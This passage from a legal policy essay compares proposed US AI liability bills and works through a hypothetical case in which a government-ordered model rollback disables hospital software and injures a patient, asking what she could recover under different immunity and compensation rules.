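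*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the bill reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The argument has some merit, because publishing a protocol lets outsiders criticize it, and a company that one disaster might bankrupt could decide not to release a useful model at all. But the bill gives companies a great deal of protection and requires very little in return. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that recklessness is not the usual standard for highly dangerous activities, where liability typically does not depend on fault. Gabriel Weil, who works in the same field, called the approach "pretty indefensible," and Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

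After the bill missed several committee deadlines, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Legislators instead advanced a bill that requires annual outside audits of large developers. Injured people could not sue under that bill, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

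The RISE Act, introduced by Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, is a more limited federal safe harbor. It covers errors by AI products that professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use in serving clients. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), the developer must publish a technical description of the model and its specification, and tell professionals about its known limits and failure modes. The bill does not protect recklessness or willful misconduct. The best argument for it is that the doctor knows the patient and can decide whether to trust the AI's answer, while the patient can still sue the doctor. But if the developer's documents don't reveal the error that matters, the doctor may have been careful, and the patient then can't recover damages from either the doctor or the developer.

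The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), from the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, rests on the view that the developer is best placed to prevent harm. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. In most design cases, the injured person would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Developers could not use contracts to waive people's rights under the bill. The bill's main advantage is predictability, because courts have been inconsistent about whether AI systems are products, and it would settle that they are.

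Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with dangers from advanced technology, go further. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would let a court consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. If a developer could not produce its test results and logs, the court could assume they were unfavorable. This addresses a real problem, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence about a model's design.

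The Future of Life Institute's other bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is almost the reverse of SB 3444. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. After an attack that killed 150 people, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. SB 3444 could excuse a careless developer after the same attack. The argument for strict liability comes from the old rule for blasting with explosives, under which the person who profits from an unusually dangerous activity pays for the damage.

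The main objection to relying on lawsuits this early, according to AI Frontiers, is that judges without much technical knowledge would be setting standards for a technology nobody fully understands. Strict liability partly avoids this problem because the court does not have to decide how much testing was enough. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so unless it also has to carry insurance, liability for a $500 billion disaster may deter it little more than liability for a $50 billion one.

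These bills could also conflict with emergency orders. Under the product liability template, complying with federal regulation does not by itself defeat a claim. If a state adopted the template and a federal official then ordered a rollback, the developer might have to argue in state court that federal law overrode the claim. A federal compliance immunity should therefore expressly preempt state law.

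### A rollback that harms a patient

The hospital in the earlier rollback example uses software that summarizes patients' records with an AI model. One evening, the government orders the developer to replace the model with an earlier version because attackers have found a way to misuse the current one. The earlier version can't read records as long as the current one can, so the hospital's software stops working. The developer has posted a notice on its website but has not contacted the hospital. A nurse who would normally see an allergy warning in the summary does not check the full chart, and gives a drug to a patient who is severely allergic to it.

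She survives with lasting injuries. She has $200,000 in medical bills that her insurer does not cover and $400,000 in lost earnings, and a jury would value her pain at $1 million, for a total of $1.6 million. How much of that she can recover depends on the law.

| Rule | From the developer | From the hospital | From a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immunity | Possibly, for careless notice or planning | Probably, for missing the allergy | Nothing |
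| Compliance immunity | Only for choices the order did not dictate | Probably | Nothing |
| PREP-style immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| PREP-style immunity with a fund | Nothing | Nothing | Up to $600,000 on the CICP's terms |

**With no immunity**, her best claim is against the hospital. The allergy was in the chart, and a careful hospital would have a procedure for nights when its software fails. She could also sue the developer for not warning its customers properly or for never testing the earlier version with their software. The developer would argue that the order caused the problem and that the nurse's mistake was the real cause of the injury. A jury might well divide the blame.

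She would have little chance of winning a suit against the government. Federal law generally bars claims over officials' policy judgments, even mistaken ones, and deciding whether a model is too dangerous to leave running is that kind of judgment. The hospital might sue the developer for its own losses, but its contract probably limits what it can recover and excuses interruptions caused by the government.

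**Compliance immunity** worded like section 707 would protect the developer for the rollback itself. The patient would argue that the poor notice did not result from compliance, because the order did not stop the developer from telephoning the hospital. That argument would be reasonable, but the developer would also have one, based on the word "indirectly" in section 707. Her claim against the hospital would be unaffected, since the hospital received no order.

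Combining this immunity with the AI LEAD Act could expose the hospital to liability. The Act lets an injured person hold the user of an AI system liable in the developer's place if the developer "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm," which arguably describes an immune developer. The hospital would point out that it is liable only to the extent the developer would have been, which should be not at all, but Congress ought to settle the question in the statutory text.

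Under the RISE Act, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or discovering a serious new way its system can fail, and it keeps its immunity in the meantime. An injury on the first night of a rollback would fall within that period.

**PREP-style immunity** would end all these claims. The developer, the hospital and the nurse would be covered persons, and the rollback would be the countermeasure. The patient would argue that the unread chart was a separate mistake. But the Second Circuit rejected a similar argument about the missing stomach drug in *Waters v. Kory*, and the nurse needed the chart only because the rollback had disabled the software. Without proof of willful misconduct, the patient would bear the whole $1.6 million. If courts followed *Dressen*, the hospital would lose its contract claim too.

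**A fund** would restore part of this. Under the CICP's terms, it would pay at most the $600,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and nothing for pain. With the VICP's allowance for pain, the maximum would be $850,000. She would have to show that the rollback caused her injury. That should be easier than showing that a vaccine caused one, because the hospital's logs would record when the software failed and when she received the drug. Unlike the CICP, the fund should obtain those records itself.

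A no-fault fund could also pay injured people who can't win an ordinary lawsuit. Suppose the nurse had followed a good backup procedure and the developer had called every hospital, but the patient had been injured anyway because checking paper charts took an hour longer. Because nobody was careless, the patient would recover nothing in court, even if there were no immunity.

Congress could also give the developer compliance immunity and make the federal government the defendant instead, as it did for swine flu vaccinations in 1976. The patient could still sue the hospital, and she could sue the government, which ordered the rollback, over the developer's conduct. She would still have to prove that someone was careless, unless the law said otherwise. But the developer could obey the order at once without leaving her to pay for its mistakes, and officials would have a financial reason to ask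 about hospitals before signing the order.
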